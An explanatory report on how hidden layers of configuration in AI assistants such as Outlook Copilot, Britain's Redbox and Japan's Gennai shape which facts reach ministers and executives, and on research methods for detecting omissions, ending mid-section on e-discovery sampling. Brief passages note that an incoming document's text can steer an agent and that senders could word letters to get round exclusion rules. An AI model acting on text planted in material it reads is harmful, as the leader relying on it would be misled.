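The layer furthest from the leader is the model's training. Once a model can predict text, a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic usually trains it further on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. If those people preferred short, confident summaries, the model will tend to write them for ministers too. Customers can't open the model and read a rule about what to include, so they can only test it. Japan's Digital Agency plans to do this for Gennai, the assistant it runs for government officials. It will compare several models this fiscal year, including whether they lean towards particular values, according to its presentation *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026).

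The vendor then adds a system prompt, which can affect even the length of a summary. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, examined what seemed to be a leaked instruction from OpenAI's GPT-5, which he suspected was accurate but could not confirm. It set the model's default level of detail as a number, with 10 as the most thorough. Any length the user requested overrode this default, so it could have affected a private secretary who asked only for "a summary", but not one who asked for two pages.

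Inside the organization, administrators decide which mailboxes and folders the assistant can reach and how long it keeps data. Other staff write templates and shared prompts. Dennen and Chernbumroong describe, for example, how Britain's DBT Assist now offers ready-made tools instead of a blank chat box. The team that builds its checker for ministerial submissions influences what counts as a clear argument.

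A leader can usually add instructions, but they might not replace the existing ones. T-Systems' *System Prompt* describes a chat product in which the prompt from an assistant's creator always applies and does not appear in the conversation. The software appends the user's personal prompt to it. If the creator wrote "no more than 300 words" and a minister adds "mention every safety concern", the model receives both instructions, but the minister sees only her own.

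Some assistants learn from their users' activity. Microsoft 365 Copilot can personalize its output using a user's chats, emails and meeting transcripts, according to Topedia's *New Microsoft 365 Copilot data processing control for Enhanced Personalization* (2025).

| Layer | What it controls | Who can change it | Who can see it | Does a change leave a record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's training | What the model treats as important when nobody has told it | The model's developer | Nobody directly; outsiders can only test the model | A new version name, if the product shows it |
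| Vendor's system prompt and starting rules | Default length, style and ranking | The vendor | Usually only the vendor | Inside the vendor, and occasionally in public |
| Administrators' settings | Available sources and features; how long data lasts | The organization's IT staff | IT staff | Often, in a log that expires |
| Templates and shared prompts | Headings, questions, things to leave out | The staff who write them | Colleagues, though some tools hide the text | Depends on the tool |
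| Leader's own instructions | Her stated priorities | The leader, or anyone who can open her settings | The same people | Outlook's help page mentions no history of changes |
| Signals learned from behavior | Who and what the assistant treats as important to her | Her habits change them; administrators can switch some off | Probably nobody, as a readable list | Probably not |

The layers that affect the most people are also the hardest to see. Microsoft says its email ranking has reached more than 2,000 organizations, so one change to its starting rules could affect all of them. A change to a leader's own instructions affects only her mail, and she can read those instructions in her settings.

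### What Outlook's administrators control

Microsoft and the user write the rules for Outlook's "Prioritize my inbox". In mid-2025, Practical 365 reported that administrators could not switch the feature off for people with Copilot licences, though that may have changed since.

Administrators have other controls. They can withhold the Copilot licence or, according to the trade blog TheITBros, restrict access to Copilot across the organization. They can also switch off the personalization that draws on chats and emails. According to Microsoft's *Policy Management in new Outlook for Windows*, they can disable a particular account's Focused Inbox, an older Outlook filter that divides mail into two tabs. These controls let an administrator decide whether the chief executive has Copilot, but not what Copilot treats as important in her mail.

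Microsoft also decides which controls administrators get. In April 2024 it withdrew the policy that had let them turn off Copilot's drafting feature in Outlook, according to HANDS ON tek's *Retirement of Policy Management for Draft with Copilot in Outlook*. It recommended that they instead use eDiscovery, a tool for searching an organization's records, with which they could look for what Copilot had already done.

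Microsoft's records of Copilot use are better than its controls. Microsoft logs some administrative changes, such as new settings for the whole organization. The log also records each Copilot exchange and the files involved, but not the wording, according to CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026). It can also include the model's name and version. Compliance managers can read transcripts in a separate Microsoft tool.

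When Copilot gives a message high priority, Outlook stores the reason as a hidden property of the message, which Practical 365 found with a technical utility. An organization could in principle collect these reasons, but a leader who missed a warning couldn't use them to learn why Copilot didn't surface it, because they explain only what Copilot did surface.

### What Britain disclosed about Redbox

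In its public record for Redbox, DSIT names the models, the responsible team and the cloud service, and gives the users as officials in the Cabinet Office, DSIT and No 10. Redbox stored what they entered for 30 days, and DSIT says that not even administrators could read it. This protected a private secretary who pasted in a sensitive draft. But if a minister had asked in March why a January submission left something out, nobody could have recovered the exchange from Redbox. (DSIT also says that developers scrutinized responses every month with the help of users' star ratings, and does not explain how they did so if the data was closed to them.)

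DSIT's record on Redbox doesn't include the prompt text. It mentions a full register of risks but publishes only two, that people may use Redbox like a search engine and that they may use it without training. Neither is about what Redbox leaves out. DSIT answers "No" under external suppliers, although the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The missing prompt probably matters less in this case than it seems. Redbox's developers put "the thinnest possible wrapper" around the models because detailed prompts helped with some tasks but produced confusing answers to others. The models' training and the officials' own requests must therefore have largely determined what was selected. DSIT also linked to Redbox's open-source code, where readers could have looked for standing instructions.

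A bigger weakness is that the record describes the tool at only one point in time. DSIT published it on 28 April 2025 and has logged no update since. When it was published, the developers were releasing a new version more than once a week. At that pace, they would have released more than thirty more versions before retiring the code in December.

### One official's view of a member of parliament

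Japan is giving ordinary officials a way to configure one another's assistants. The new agents in Gennai, the government's AI platform, can use "skills" that officials write themselves. According to the Digital Agency, a skill combines a procedure with criteria for judgment, reference material, checks, an output format and exceptions. The agency also plans a shared library from which officials in any ministry could download a colleague's skill and adapt it.

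Jiji Press' *ＡＩ源内、複数作業を自動化＝政府、「エージェント機能」付与* gives the example of officials drafting ministers' answers for the Diet, Japan's parliament. A veteran official could note in a skill that a certain member asks a lot of questions about data, and colleagues elsewhere could use that skill in their own drafts. The skill library had not opened when Jiji reported this in October 2026, so the example shows what the government intends.

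The veteran may be right about most of the member's questions. But if the member asks why one widow waited a year for her pension, the skill could lead the assistant to fill the answer with average processing times and leave out the widow's case. The minister would read a well-organized draft without knowing that an official he has never met had shaped it, and the member would not know that the note existed.

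Writing the veteran's opinion into a skill lets colleagues read and correct it, and keep it after he retires. But if ten ministries download a skill that contains a mistake, their ministers may all misjudge the same member in the same way.

Drafts made with Gennai already reach ministers. The Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026) shows that officials have had a set of AI apps for preparing Diet answers since March 2026. In May, Hisashi Matsumoto, then digital minister, told the upper house that his staff had drafted that day's answer with Gennai and checked the facts, and that he had reviewed and approved it. When a member asked how much of the work AI had done, Matsumoto said it was hard to quantify, according to UDN's *日本政府AI「源內」上路 數位大臣曝國會答詢也靠AI*.

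The Digital Agency has written a 53-page standard for Gennai. Mynavi News' *政府職員18万人がAIエージェントを自作へ、デジタル庁「源内」は何ができる？* (2026) reports that the standard requires developers to manage changes and keep an audit trail, and users to check what the AI produces. An official who edits a skill may count only as a user, so it isn't clear that anyone has to record who changed the note about the member. The standard also warns officials that the text of an incoming document can influence what an agent does, so senders can affect summaries too. The agency plans to release more of Gennai's code around February 2027, but the release will not include officials' skills or the government's logs.

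### "Leave out routine complaints"

The chief executive of a company repairing a bridge gets about 40 complaints a week, mostly about noise and dust. Her chief of staff manages the settings of her AI assistant. In January he tells it to "leave out routine complaints", which most people would think sensible.

The model's training determines which messages it classifies as routine. Suppose a haulage firm writes, "Our lorries jolt at the north end, and this is the third time I've told you." A model may classify this as another complaint about the road surface, whereas an engineer might suspect a faulty bridge bearing.

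In Outlook, the new instruction also conflicts with the chief executive's earlier one, which made customer complaints high priority. Microsoft doesn't explain what Copilot does when instructions conflict. If administrators have not connected the company's complaints mailbox, neither instruction affects the complaints that arrive there, because the assistant never processes them.

The rule makes the most difference if the chief of staff adds it to the template for her daily brief. Outlook would leave a low-priority email in the inbox, but the brief would omit it. If the assistant also learns from her behavior, the rule could reinforce itself. She would stop opening complaints she no longer saw, and the assistant might treat this as a lack of interest.

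She would notice that her brief was shorter, but probably not that it didn't mention jolting lorries or that a model had decided which complaints were routine. She might discover the rule if the haulier rang to ask why nobody had answered. After a month, she might congratulate the site team on controlling the dust, because the complaints in her brief had fallen from 40 a week to two.

If she became suspicious, she could check the instructions in Outlook's Copilot settings. She could also ask Copilot to list her inbox rules, a function Microsoft planned for April 2026, according to itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot*. But rules for moving mail are separate from instructions about priority, so the list might omit what she was looking for.

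The change would be easier to trace if the chief of staff had made it in an agent built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents. Microsoft's audit log records updates to these agents but in February did not cover other kinds, according to Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026). Topedia reports that the log keeps entries for up to 180 days, or 365 with a more expensive licence. On the cheaper licence, an entry from 10 January would be gone by the middle of July.

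### When the model changes but the instruction doesn't

In June, the vendor replaces the model used for the chief executive's brief. The old model happened to keep any complaint that mentioned a vehicle, but the new one classifies most of them as routine. The instruction hasn't changed since the chief of staff wrote it in January, so he has no reason to look at it again.

This example is invented, and nobody seems to have published research measuring how an update changed what a leader's assistant surfaced. The nearest evidence is Peters and Chin-Yee's research on summaries of scientific papers, in which newer models tended to overgeneralize more than older ones. A newer model can be better in most respects and still drop more of the conditions a leader needs.

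The updates themselves are much easier to document. The Digital Agency listed three models for Gennai's chat tool in November 2025. By March 2026 it listed four, having added Claude Sonnet 4.6. The list in its September presentation is still dated March but no longer includes Claude Sonnet 4.5. Officials choose which model to use, so two colleagues could also get different summaries of the same paper on the same day.

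A new model can come with a new system prompt, the standing instructions the vendor gives it. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude chat service in an archive that goes back to July 2024. Willison (2026) says it is the only major AI lab to do this for its chat systems. He split the archive into files so that readers can compare successive versions, and wrote detailed notes on what changed between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Someone who switched from one to the other in Claude chat got a different model and a different prompt at once. If her summaries changed, she could not easily tell which had caused it. Most other vendors don't publish their prompts, so their customers can't compare them this way.

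Vendors can also withdraw a feature that a leader relies on. In 2025 Microsoft began adding a "priority view" to Outlook's mobile app, which gathered important emails and those needing a reply from the previous one to three days. In February 2026 it removed the view because of user feedback and costs, according to a copy of its notice in itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft Outlook for iOS/Android*. An executive who used the view would have lost it without anyone at her company making a decision. A change in how an assistant interprets the word "routine" would be harder for her to notice than a missing feature, because only the selection of complaints on her screen would change.

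### Publishing prompts, logging changes and signing off exclusions

One remedy is to publish the prompts, which would help outsiders interpret omissions, for example in the Home Office's asylum summaries. It can also help people fix a bad prompt. In *Feedback on AI Summarisation*, a thread on the support forum of the discussion software Discourse, someone answered a complaint by posting the summary prompt and suggesting an improvement to an example in it. But a prompt can reveal little about what a summary will include. The Discourse prompt includes instructions to aim for 400 words or less and to cite "noteworthy" posts. Two models could follow them faithfully and cite different posts, so a reader who wanted to know the prompt's effect would have to run it with the same model on the same text.

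Governments can object that publishing a prompt makes an assistant easier to manipulate. That is a good reason to withhold a named minister's exclusion rules, since people could write their letters to get around them, but a weaker reason to withhold a general instruction such as "list the decisions first". Vendors can also say that their prompts are trade secrets, because a competitor could copy wording that took months to refine. Anthropic has published its chat prompts for more than two years, so at least one large vendor evidently considers the risk acceptable. Neither objection applies to showing a leader the templates her own office uses.

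A log of changes would reveal less to outsiders and cost little. For each change, it would give the date, the author, the old and new wording, and the model version. It could leave out everything the leader read or typed, so the office could keep it much longer than Redbox's 30 days. The office should log only changes that could affect selection, because nobody will read an entry for every software release. The log would still miss any change the vendor made without telling the office. A contract could require the vendor to announce new models and keep the old one available for a few weeks, so the office could run the same papers through both.

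The leader could also approve each exclusion rule herself, since there should be few enough of them. But she would probably approve "leave out routine complaints" in two seconds because it sounds reasonable, without learning which complaints the model considers routine. The chief of staff could show her the 38 complaints that the rule would have excluded last week. At ten seconds each, they would take her just over six minutes to read, and she might stop at the one about jolting lorries. She would need to repeat this whenever the model changed, so somebody would have to tell her when it did.

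## Can a reader or a second model notice what is missing?

If the transport minister's brief says "the bearing passed its tests", she can ask how many tests there were, but nothing prompts her to ask about the engineer's request for another one if the brief leaves it out. She might notice the gap if she knew enough about bridges, or a second model might compare the brief with the documents and warn her. Most of the evidence on how well readers or second models catch omissions comes from medicine, where researchers can remove a fact on purpose and count who notices. None of the readers in those studies was a minister, a director or a senior official.

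### What readers catch

Biro and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in AI-drafted messages to patients and had physicians review the messages. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors, according to Fox and colleagues, who collected the published results on this question.

The physicians therefore missed most mistakes of both kinds, and omissions do not seem to have been harder for them to notice. They had no source document to compare the messages with, so those who noticed an omission presumably knew what such a message ought to contain. A private secretary who has handled fifty submissions about bridges may likewise know that such a submission should give the test temperature, but a minister three weeks into the job probably doesn't.

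Seeing the source seems to help readers notice omissions. In another study cited by Fox and colleagues, clinicians who could see the source document found 50.4% of omissions. Twelve radiologists found an average of 62% of the words missing from reports, though individual scores ranged from 42% to 92%. Their task was easier, because a reader can tell from the rest of a report that a word is missing.

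To find what is missing from her two-page brief, the minister would have to compare it with the 300 pages it summarizes. Links from each statement to its source would help her check what the brief says, and she might notice a condition that the assistant had cut from the same passage. But if the brief never uses the appendix with the test results, no link will lead her to it.

It is harder to judge whether officials decide differently after reading a summary. The Home Office's asylum pilot is not a good test of this because specialists had already removed the summaries they considered faulty. Caseworkers reported few bad summaries after the rollout, but they may have noticed others without reporting them.

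A department could test its own officials in an afternoon. It would give half of them a brief that included the bearing results and the other half the same brief without them, both with links to the full folder. It would then count how many in each group opened the folder, how many asked about the bearing, and how many approved the reopening.

### Finding the missing lines of a poem

A second model can read all 300 pages, so it could be used to look for omissions. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a much simpler version of this task in *AbsenceBench*. They gave models a poem, a sequence of numbers or a set of changes to computer code, along with a copy that had about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing.

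The researchers scored each answer by F1, which combines the share of missing lines that the model listed with the share of its listed lines that were missing, so a model could not do well by copying out the whole poem. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 71.2% on average, and none scored above 40% on the code. A short program that compared the two versions line by line would have solved the task.

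The same models were very good at finding added text. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99%. On code with the same kind of insertions, the models scored at least 86%.

Fu and colleagues think the cause may lie in a mechanism called attention. As a model processes each piece of text, it compares it with a kind of label, called a key, attached to every earlier piece, and draws information from the best matches. The model can attend to an inserted line because the line has keys like any other text, but a deleted line leaves no keys in the edited copy.

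To test this idea, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had removed something. The average score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, rose from 66.9% to 83.3%. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows the model where to look, which would help a person checking a poem too.

These models are from early 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better. Even a perfect score would give the minister only limited reassurance. AbsenceBench supplies both versions of a document and deletes whole lines from one. A two-page brief is supposed to leave out most of the 300 pages, so the checker has to decide which omissions matter.

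### Asking a model whether anything is missing

Fox and colleagues, who counted the errors in medical notes written by AI note-takers, tested in a second study whether models can find omissions in such notes. The usual check is a "judge", a second model that reads the transcript and the note and reports any problems.

The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with a corrected note and a copy containing one deliberate error. In 298 pairs the copy was missing a fact, and in the other 202 it contained something added or altered. Removing facts cleanly was hard because information is repeated within notes. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed the researchers' checks, often because the fact was still there in other words or the note no longer read naturally.

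The eight basic judges covered every combination of three choices. The prompt asked the judge to check either that the note was faithful to the transcript or that it was both faithful and complete. The judge either answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10. It did this either once or eight times, with the eight answers combined.

The researchers first measured how often a judge rated the flawed note below its corrected twin, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. Fox and colleagues conclude that judges "verify presence, not absence". The physicians in Biro's experiment showed no such gap, so the gap may be specific to models.

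Outside an experiment, a judge must decide whether to flag a note without a corrected version to compare it with. The judge that did best of the eight on the paired measure flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Judges that gave a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged over 40% of the notes with an omission, but also about 32% of the complete ones.

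Changing the wording helped a little with another judge the researchers tested, which came from their own production work and whose prompt stated that omissions were not errors. Deleting that statement did not help. Telling the judge to report important omissions raised the share it caught to 25.6%, from 13.1% with the statement only deleted. It flagged 12.1% of complete notes with either wording.

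A program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the higher-scoring versions raised scores on 20 consultations, but the gains disappeared on 47 new ones.

### Five presence checks on a memo

The remedy that worked was to have a model list the facts in the source and then check whether each one appears in the summary, instead of asking whether anything was missing.

Suppose the engineer's memo contains five facts, and the minister's assistant summarizes it as "The deck is finished and the bearing has passed its load tests. The team recommends reopening on 14 November." The recommendation comes from the meeting. A judge checking each statement against the documents would find them all true.

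A presence check starts from the memo:

| Fact in the memo | Importance | In the brief? |
|---|---|---|
| Workers have finished the deck | Supporting | Present |
| The bearing passed both load tests | Critical | Present |
| Both tests took place at 3°C | Critical | Absent |
| The engineer wants a third test before she signs | Critical | Absent |
| Painters will finish the railings in spring | Peripheral | Absent |

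The model makes the list before it sees the brief, so the brief cannot influence the list. The model then answers a narrow question for each row, such as "Does the brief state that both tests took place at 3°C?" A simple rule flags the brief if any critical fact is absent. In this example, the rule would flag two missing facts and ignore the railings.

The list has to keep the facts separate. If the second and third rows were combined into "the bearing passed both tests at 3°C", a checker might count that fact as present even though the brief contains only half of it.

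The rule also works better than an average, meaning the share of facts that are present. The brief contains two of the five facts, a low 40%, but a real document has many more facts. Fox and colleagues' method checked about 38 per note, so one missing fact lowered the average by less than three percentage points. Flagging notes by their average caught 7.6% of those with an omission. The rule caught 20.6% using the same answers, with the same rate of false alarms.

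### How much the presence checks recover

Fox and colleagues tested two versions of the method. The first uses separate steps to list the facts, grade their importance and check each one. The second does everything in a single prompt, which the prompt-rewriting program had written in an earlier run. The single-prompt version did badly at first because the researchers had not let the judge reason. When they let the judge reason at length, this version became the best detector in the study.

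| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Presence checks in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Presence checks in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The separate steps cost $0.45 a note and identify the missing fact. The single prompt costs about a tenth as much but returns only a score, so someone still has to find out what is missing. Both methods did better on omissions graded critical, where the separate steps caught 39.7% and the single prompt caught 58.9%.

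These are real improvements, but a brief that passes the check could still easily have an omission. Suppose 20 of every 100 briefs lack something critical, and the single prompt performs on briefs as it did on all the medical notes. It would flag about seven of the 20, and five of the 80 complete briefs. Of the 88 unflagged briefs, about 13 would still have an omission. A minister whose brief passed would face a 14% risk of a critical omission instead of 20%.

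Both methods also usually miss an omission when the fact still appears elsewhere in the text. Suppose the brief leaves the third test out of its recommendation but lists "£6,000 for a third bearing test" under costs on page two. A presence check may count the test as present, but a minister who reads only the recommendation won't see it. In the study, the separate steps caught none of the 57 omissions of this kind, and the single prompt caught four. The remaining mention was nearly always under a different heading.

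The results were less clear on real notes than on constructed ones. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the census notes with a confirmed omission, but it also flagged 44.2% of those in which the census had found no errors. Some of those flags may have been right, because the census could have missed errors. After the researchers adjusted the prompt's threshold, it caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The best of the eight judges caught 29.9%, with a rate of 9.8%, so the prompt's advantage was much smaller than on the constructed notes. An office would need a set of its own briefs, already checked for completeness, to choose a threshold.

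The main results come from one family of models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, used as the judge, caught 16.5% of omissions when asked an ordinary question about faithfulness and completeness, and 22.1% with the separate presence checks, both with 2.1% false alarms. The simple question may therefore be more useful with a better model. The original judge also got better at finding omissions with more reasoning, but it still did much worse than the presence checks.

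A cruder version of the method, with different prompts and another model listing the facts, ranked the flawed notes below their unflawed counterparts about as well. This is a fairly good answer to the objection that the method resembles the way Fox and colleagues built their test, which also began with a list of facts from the transcript. A physician also sided with the presence checks in all ten disagreements reviewed without knowing which method had produced which judgement, though the physician was a member of the research team.

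The presence check with separate steps was also poor at spotting invented or altered content, because adding a false statement to a note removes none of the true ones. An office that used it would need an ordinary judge as well.

### Learning what matters from past summaries

The third column of the memo's table depends on the second, because the rule applies to a missing fact only if someone has graded it critical. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) tried to learn how important a fact is from what clinicians had chosen to write down.

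The researchers used the records of 5,000 hospital admissions, each with a clinician's account of the patient's stay. A language model labelled 2.9 million sentences from the records according to whether that account included their content. The researchers then trained a smaller model to predict these labels for new patients. The smaller model ranks every sentence in a new record. A language model then checks whether the top 100 appear in the AI-written summary, and the software shows the clinician those that don't.

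For 25 admissions, two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates from this system and from a competing system that used a language model to judge importance. They did not know which system had produced each candidate.

| Result | OmitEHR | Language model judging importance |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that at least one clinician confirmed | 141 of 250 | 83 of 250 |
| Candidates that both clinicians confirmed | 71 of 250 | 17 of 250 |

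OmitEHR's candidates were clearly better, and a check took under 20 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13. But the clinicians disagreed about many of the candidates, and the AI-written explanation of context that came with each one may have swayed them. The comparison also included no sentences known to be unimportant, which would have shown whether the clinicians tended to confirm whatever they saw.

Lin and colleagues did not measure how many omissions the system missed, because clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences for each admission. It may have missed many, since the top 100 sentences included, on average, only 52% of those the labels marked as important. The system never checks the other important sentences against the summary, though some may repeat information in the top 100.

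A ministry with twenty years of submissions and the papers behind them could try the same approach. It would have far fewer examples than a hospital, and they would be less alike. The model would also pick up the habits of whoever wrote the past summaries. If officials had usually cut engineers' doubts from those summaries, the model would learn to treat such doubts as unimportant and would not look for them when checking the minister's brief.

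### Changing one fact in the source

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests whether a summary depends on a particular fact by altering that fact in the source. Suppose the engineer's memo gives the test temperature as 3°C, and we change it to 12°C. A model should then assign a lower likelihood to a brief that mentions 3°C, because the brief no longer matches the memo. If the brief never mentioned the temperature, its likelihood should hardly change.

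The method gives a model the memo and then the finished brief, and records the probability the model assigns to each token of the brief. Let ℓ be the average of the logarithms of those probabilities, where a value nearer zero means that the brief is more likely. The method calculates

Δ = ℓ(brief, given the original memo) − ℓ(brief, given the altered memo).

To use invented numbers, if ℓ falls from −1.20 to −1.45 when the temperature changes, Δ is 0.25, which suggests that the brief includes the fact. If ℓ falls only to −1.21, Δ is 0.01, and the brief has probably left the fact out. Repeating the test with other temperatures and averaging the results makes the outcome depend less on any one replacement.

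The test data came from meetings, which are closer to a minister's work than hospital records are. Karkehabadi and colleagues used 80 pairs of summaries, in which one summary included a chosen fact and the other omitted it. They measured how often a randomly chosen summary with an omission was rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without, where guessing would give 0.5. Across four models, the method scored between 0.76 and 0.83, while the best text-only alternative scored 0.64. When the researchers paired the alterations with the wrong facts, the results fell almost to chance, so the method does respond to the specific fact.

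But wording also affects the measure. Changing "the tests took place at 3°C" to "the engineers tested it at 3°C" alters no facts but can also make the brief less likely. After the researchers corrected for this, the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.62, which is not much better than guessing.

The method also needs the model's probability for each token, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show. The researchers gave the models only 3,500 characters of each source, which is about a page and a half of the minister's 300 pages. Somebody also has to choose the temperature as the fact to alter, a step that Karkehabadi and colleagues explicitly leave out of the method.

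### Deciding which facts matter

MED-OMIT, an older method described by Lin and colleagues, comes closest to testing importance directly. It lists the facts in a medical conversation, finds those missing from the note, and weights each by how much it changes a simulated list of possible diagnoses. For the minister, a model could recommend whether to reopen the bridge, first with the test temperature and then without it. If the recommendation changed, the fact would be important. This is close to asking whether the minister herself would have decided differently, but the model might be less cautious about bridges than she is, or lack information she has, such as a vote next week.

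The alternative is to have a model grade each fact, but grades from different models differ unless someone defines the grades. Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same 171 details from medical consultations. The models' agreement was 0.177 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of 52 details that one model graded "supporting", the other graded 37 "critical".

The researchers then wrote a one-page rubric of definitions, examples and tests to apply in order. With it, agreement between two models rose to 0.662. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, because it came from a different pair of models and a larger set of details. With the rubric, agreement on the original, harder type of comparison was 0.50 to 0.56, still a large improvement.

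Most of the rubric's tests could be adapted for a minister:

| Test for a medical note | Version for a minister's brief | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Would the next clinician do something different? If so, the fact is critical | Would she decide differently, wait, or ask another question? | Both tests took place at 3°C |
| Does leaving it out remove a safeguard or create a hidden risk? If so, it is critical | Does it hide a condition or an objection that could matter later? | The bridge must close if the temperature falls below −5°C |
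| Does leaving it out weaken the record? If so, it is supporting | Would someone reviewing the decision need it? | The date of the inspection |
| None of these? It is peripheral | The same | The railings need painting |

The rubric for a minister's brief would also have to name the decision the brief is for, because a model can't grade the importance of a fact like the drainage survey without that information. A medical rubric can leave this out because most notes serve the same purpose, to help whoever treats the patient next.

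Some facts should automatically count as critical, as a drug allergy does in medicine. A minister's office might list the number and conditions of safety tests, objections from anyone who has to sign off the work, legal advice against the recommendation, and irreversible steps. A board might add conflicts of interest and the risk of breaking loan terms. Each office could take examples from its own past decisions, especially those that went wrong because the leader had not seen something.

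The list must be short, or the leader will get too many warnings. When Fox and colleagues also flagged notes for missing "supporting" facts, their method caught 59.0% of omissions, up from 24.6%, but it also flagged 35.7% of complete notes. An office could accept that many false alarms for the few decisions that are dangerous or irreversible, and ignore missing supporting facts for the rest.

If the private secretary who drafts the briefs writes the rubric alone, it may repeat his blind spots. An engineer and someone who opposed the last reopening would probably add different examples. The minister should see the finished rubric, because it sets out what her office thinks she needs to know.

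The office could test a draft by having two people grade the same thirty facts separately, with the documents in front of them and enough time to read them. When a physician on Fox's team graded ten facts that the presence checks had treated as critical and absent, the physician at first agreed that only one was critical, then six after a second look with more context. If two officials who know the bridge disagree that much, a model applying their rubric will not resolve the disagreement.

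Even a good rubric covers only the facts on its list, and every method here draws that list from documents someone has already given to the software. If the contractor's letter about the bearing is still in a folder of low-priority email, a presence check on the brief will not reveal the omission.

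## How can an organization check what never reached the leader?

Nobody has time to read everything in the transport minister's low-priority folder, where the contractor's letter may be, but reading a random sample is enough to estimate how much the assistant missed. Lawyers have checked their own document searches this way for years. There seems to be no published case of an office doing this with a leader's inbox, so the evidence here comes from litigation and the figures for the minister are invented.

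### Sampling what a search left behind

Before an American civil trial, each side must hand over relevant documents, which can mean searching millions of emails. Lawyers call the documents that a search rejects the null set. The elusion rate is the share of the null set that is actually relevant, and an elusion test estimates it by having someone read a random sample of the set. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack defined these terms in a glossary that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois quoted in *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018).

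The drug company objected that a test would be expensive but offered no evidence, and the court ordered the test. The court also said that lawyers might not volunteer for a test because "[s]ometimes, the answer is bad."

The closest existing example seems to be a project to archive a governor's email. In *The elephant in the room* (Page, 2018), the Library of Virginia describes using AI to help process 1.5 million emails from Tim Kaine's time as governor. The archivists were preparing the emails for researchers after he left office, so their work doesn't show what he missed as governor.

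### A test on one month's mail

Suppose the minister's assistant handles 4,000 messages in a month and surfaces 400, of which 120 mattered. A reviewer reads a random 300 of the other 3,600 and finds three that mattered:

- elusion rate = 3 / 300 = 1%
- estimated number missed = 1% × 3,600 = 36
- recall = 120 / (120 + 36) = 77%

Recall is the share of important messages that the assistant surfaced. The assistant missed nearly a quarter of the important messages even though its elusion rate, the share of unsurfaced messages that were important, was only 1%. If only 20 of the 400 surfaced messages had been important, the same elusion rate would mean a recall of 20/56, or 36%. A vendor that advertises a low elusion rate has therefore left out the number of important messages surfaced, which is also needed to calculate recall.

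Three messages are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, which corresponds to between seven and 104 missed messages and a recall of 94% to 54%. Even if the sample had contained no missed messages, the assistant could still have missed up to 36. This follows from a rule of thumb called the rule of three: if a sample of n contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, which is 1% here.

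Lawyers often read about 2,400 documents, enough to estimate any percentage to within two points with 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls the profession's attachment to the number 2,399 an "odd fixation". *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out that people who quote this margin of error usually just mean a sample of that size. The margin applies to the elusion rate, and two percentage points would be 72 messages a month for the minister.

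Repeating the small test is easier. If the reviewer reads 300 messages every month and over a year finds 36 that mattered, the interval for recall narrows to between 71% and 83%, provided nobody changes the assistant during that year. Splitting the reading into 75 messages a week would also give the office a chance of finding a missed message in time to answer it.

### Two critical messages among 3,600

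The test treats a missed invitation and a missed safety warning alike, as long as both mattered. Suppose only two of the 3,600 messages are critical. The chance that the sample of 300 includes at least one of them is

1 − (3,300/3,600 × 3,299/3,599) ≈ 16%.

To have a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 2,800 messages.

A reviewer can improve her chances of finding critical messages by reading more of the mail where a miss would be most serious. Suppose the assistant left out 3,600 messages, two of them critical, and 200 of the 3,600 came from engineers, regulators and people who had never written before. If both critical messages are among those 200 and she reads 100 of them at random, she has a 75% chance of finding at least one. She can also read a random 200 of the other 3,400 and estimate the misses in each group separately. But if both critical messages are in the larger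 group, because they came from senders she did not think of, her chance falls to 11%.

A random sample may find little of what a search missed, as a patent dispute involving neck fans shows. In 2023, Favro, in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, settled an argument over emails that one company's searches had not returned. The company had sampled 2,397 of 590,706 documents and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Its opponent then asked for another search that included two people's names. That search returned 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample.

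Favro concluded that the low elusion rate might be misleading and ordered the company to review the results of another search. He was right to order more searching, but the result doesn't show that the test failed. A sample of that size had about a 90% chance of missing all 28 documents, and the two relevant documents it did find already implied that roughly 500 remained. The sample provided a rough estimate of how many relevant documents were missing, and the search on names found specific ones.

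The minister's office could do both. Before she decides about the bridge, her private secretary could search the mail the assistant didn't show her for the word "bearing", which would take a minute. The search would still miss a message from a haulier who wrote only that his lorries jolt at the north end.

A missed message also does less harm if the leader learns the same thing from another one. Roitblat (2022), in *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery*, used modeling and two data sets to estimate how likely missed documents are to contain topics that are absent from the documents found. He concluded that they are unlikely to, even when recall is only moderate. If four people have written to the minister about the bearing, she can miss one message and still learn about the problem. But lawsuits usually concern past events that many people have written about, whereas the first warning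 of a new problem may be the only one.

### Messages that a person removed

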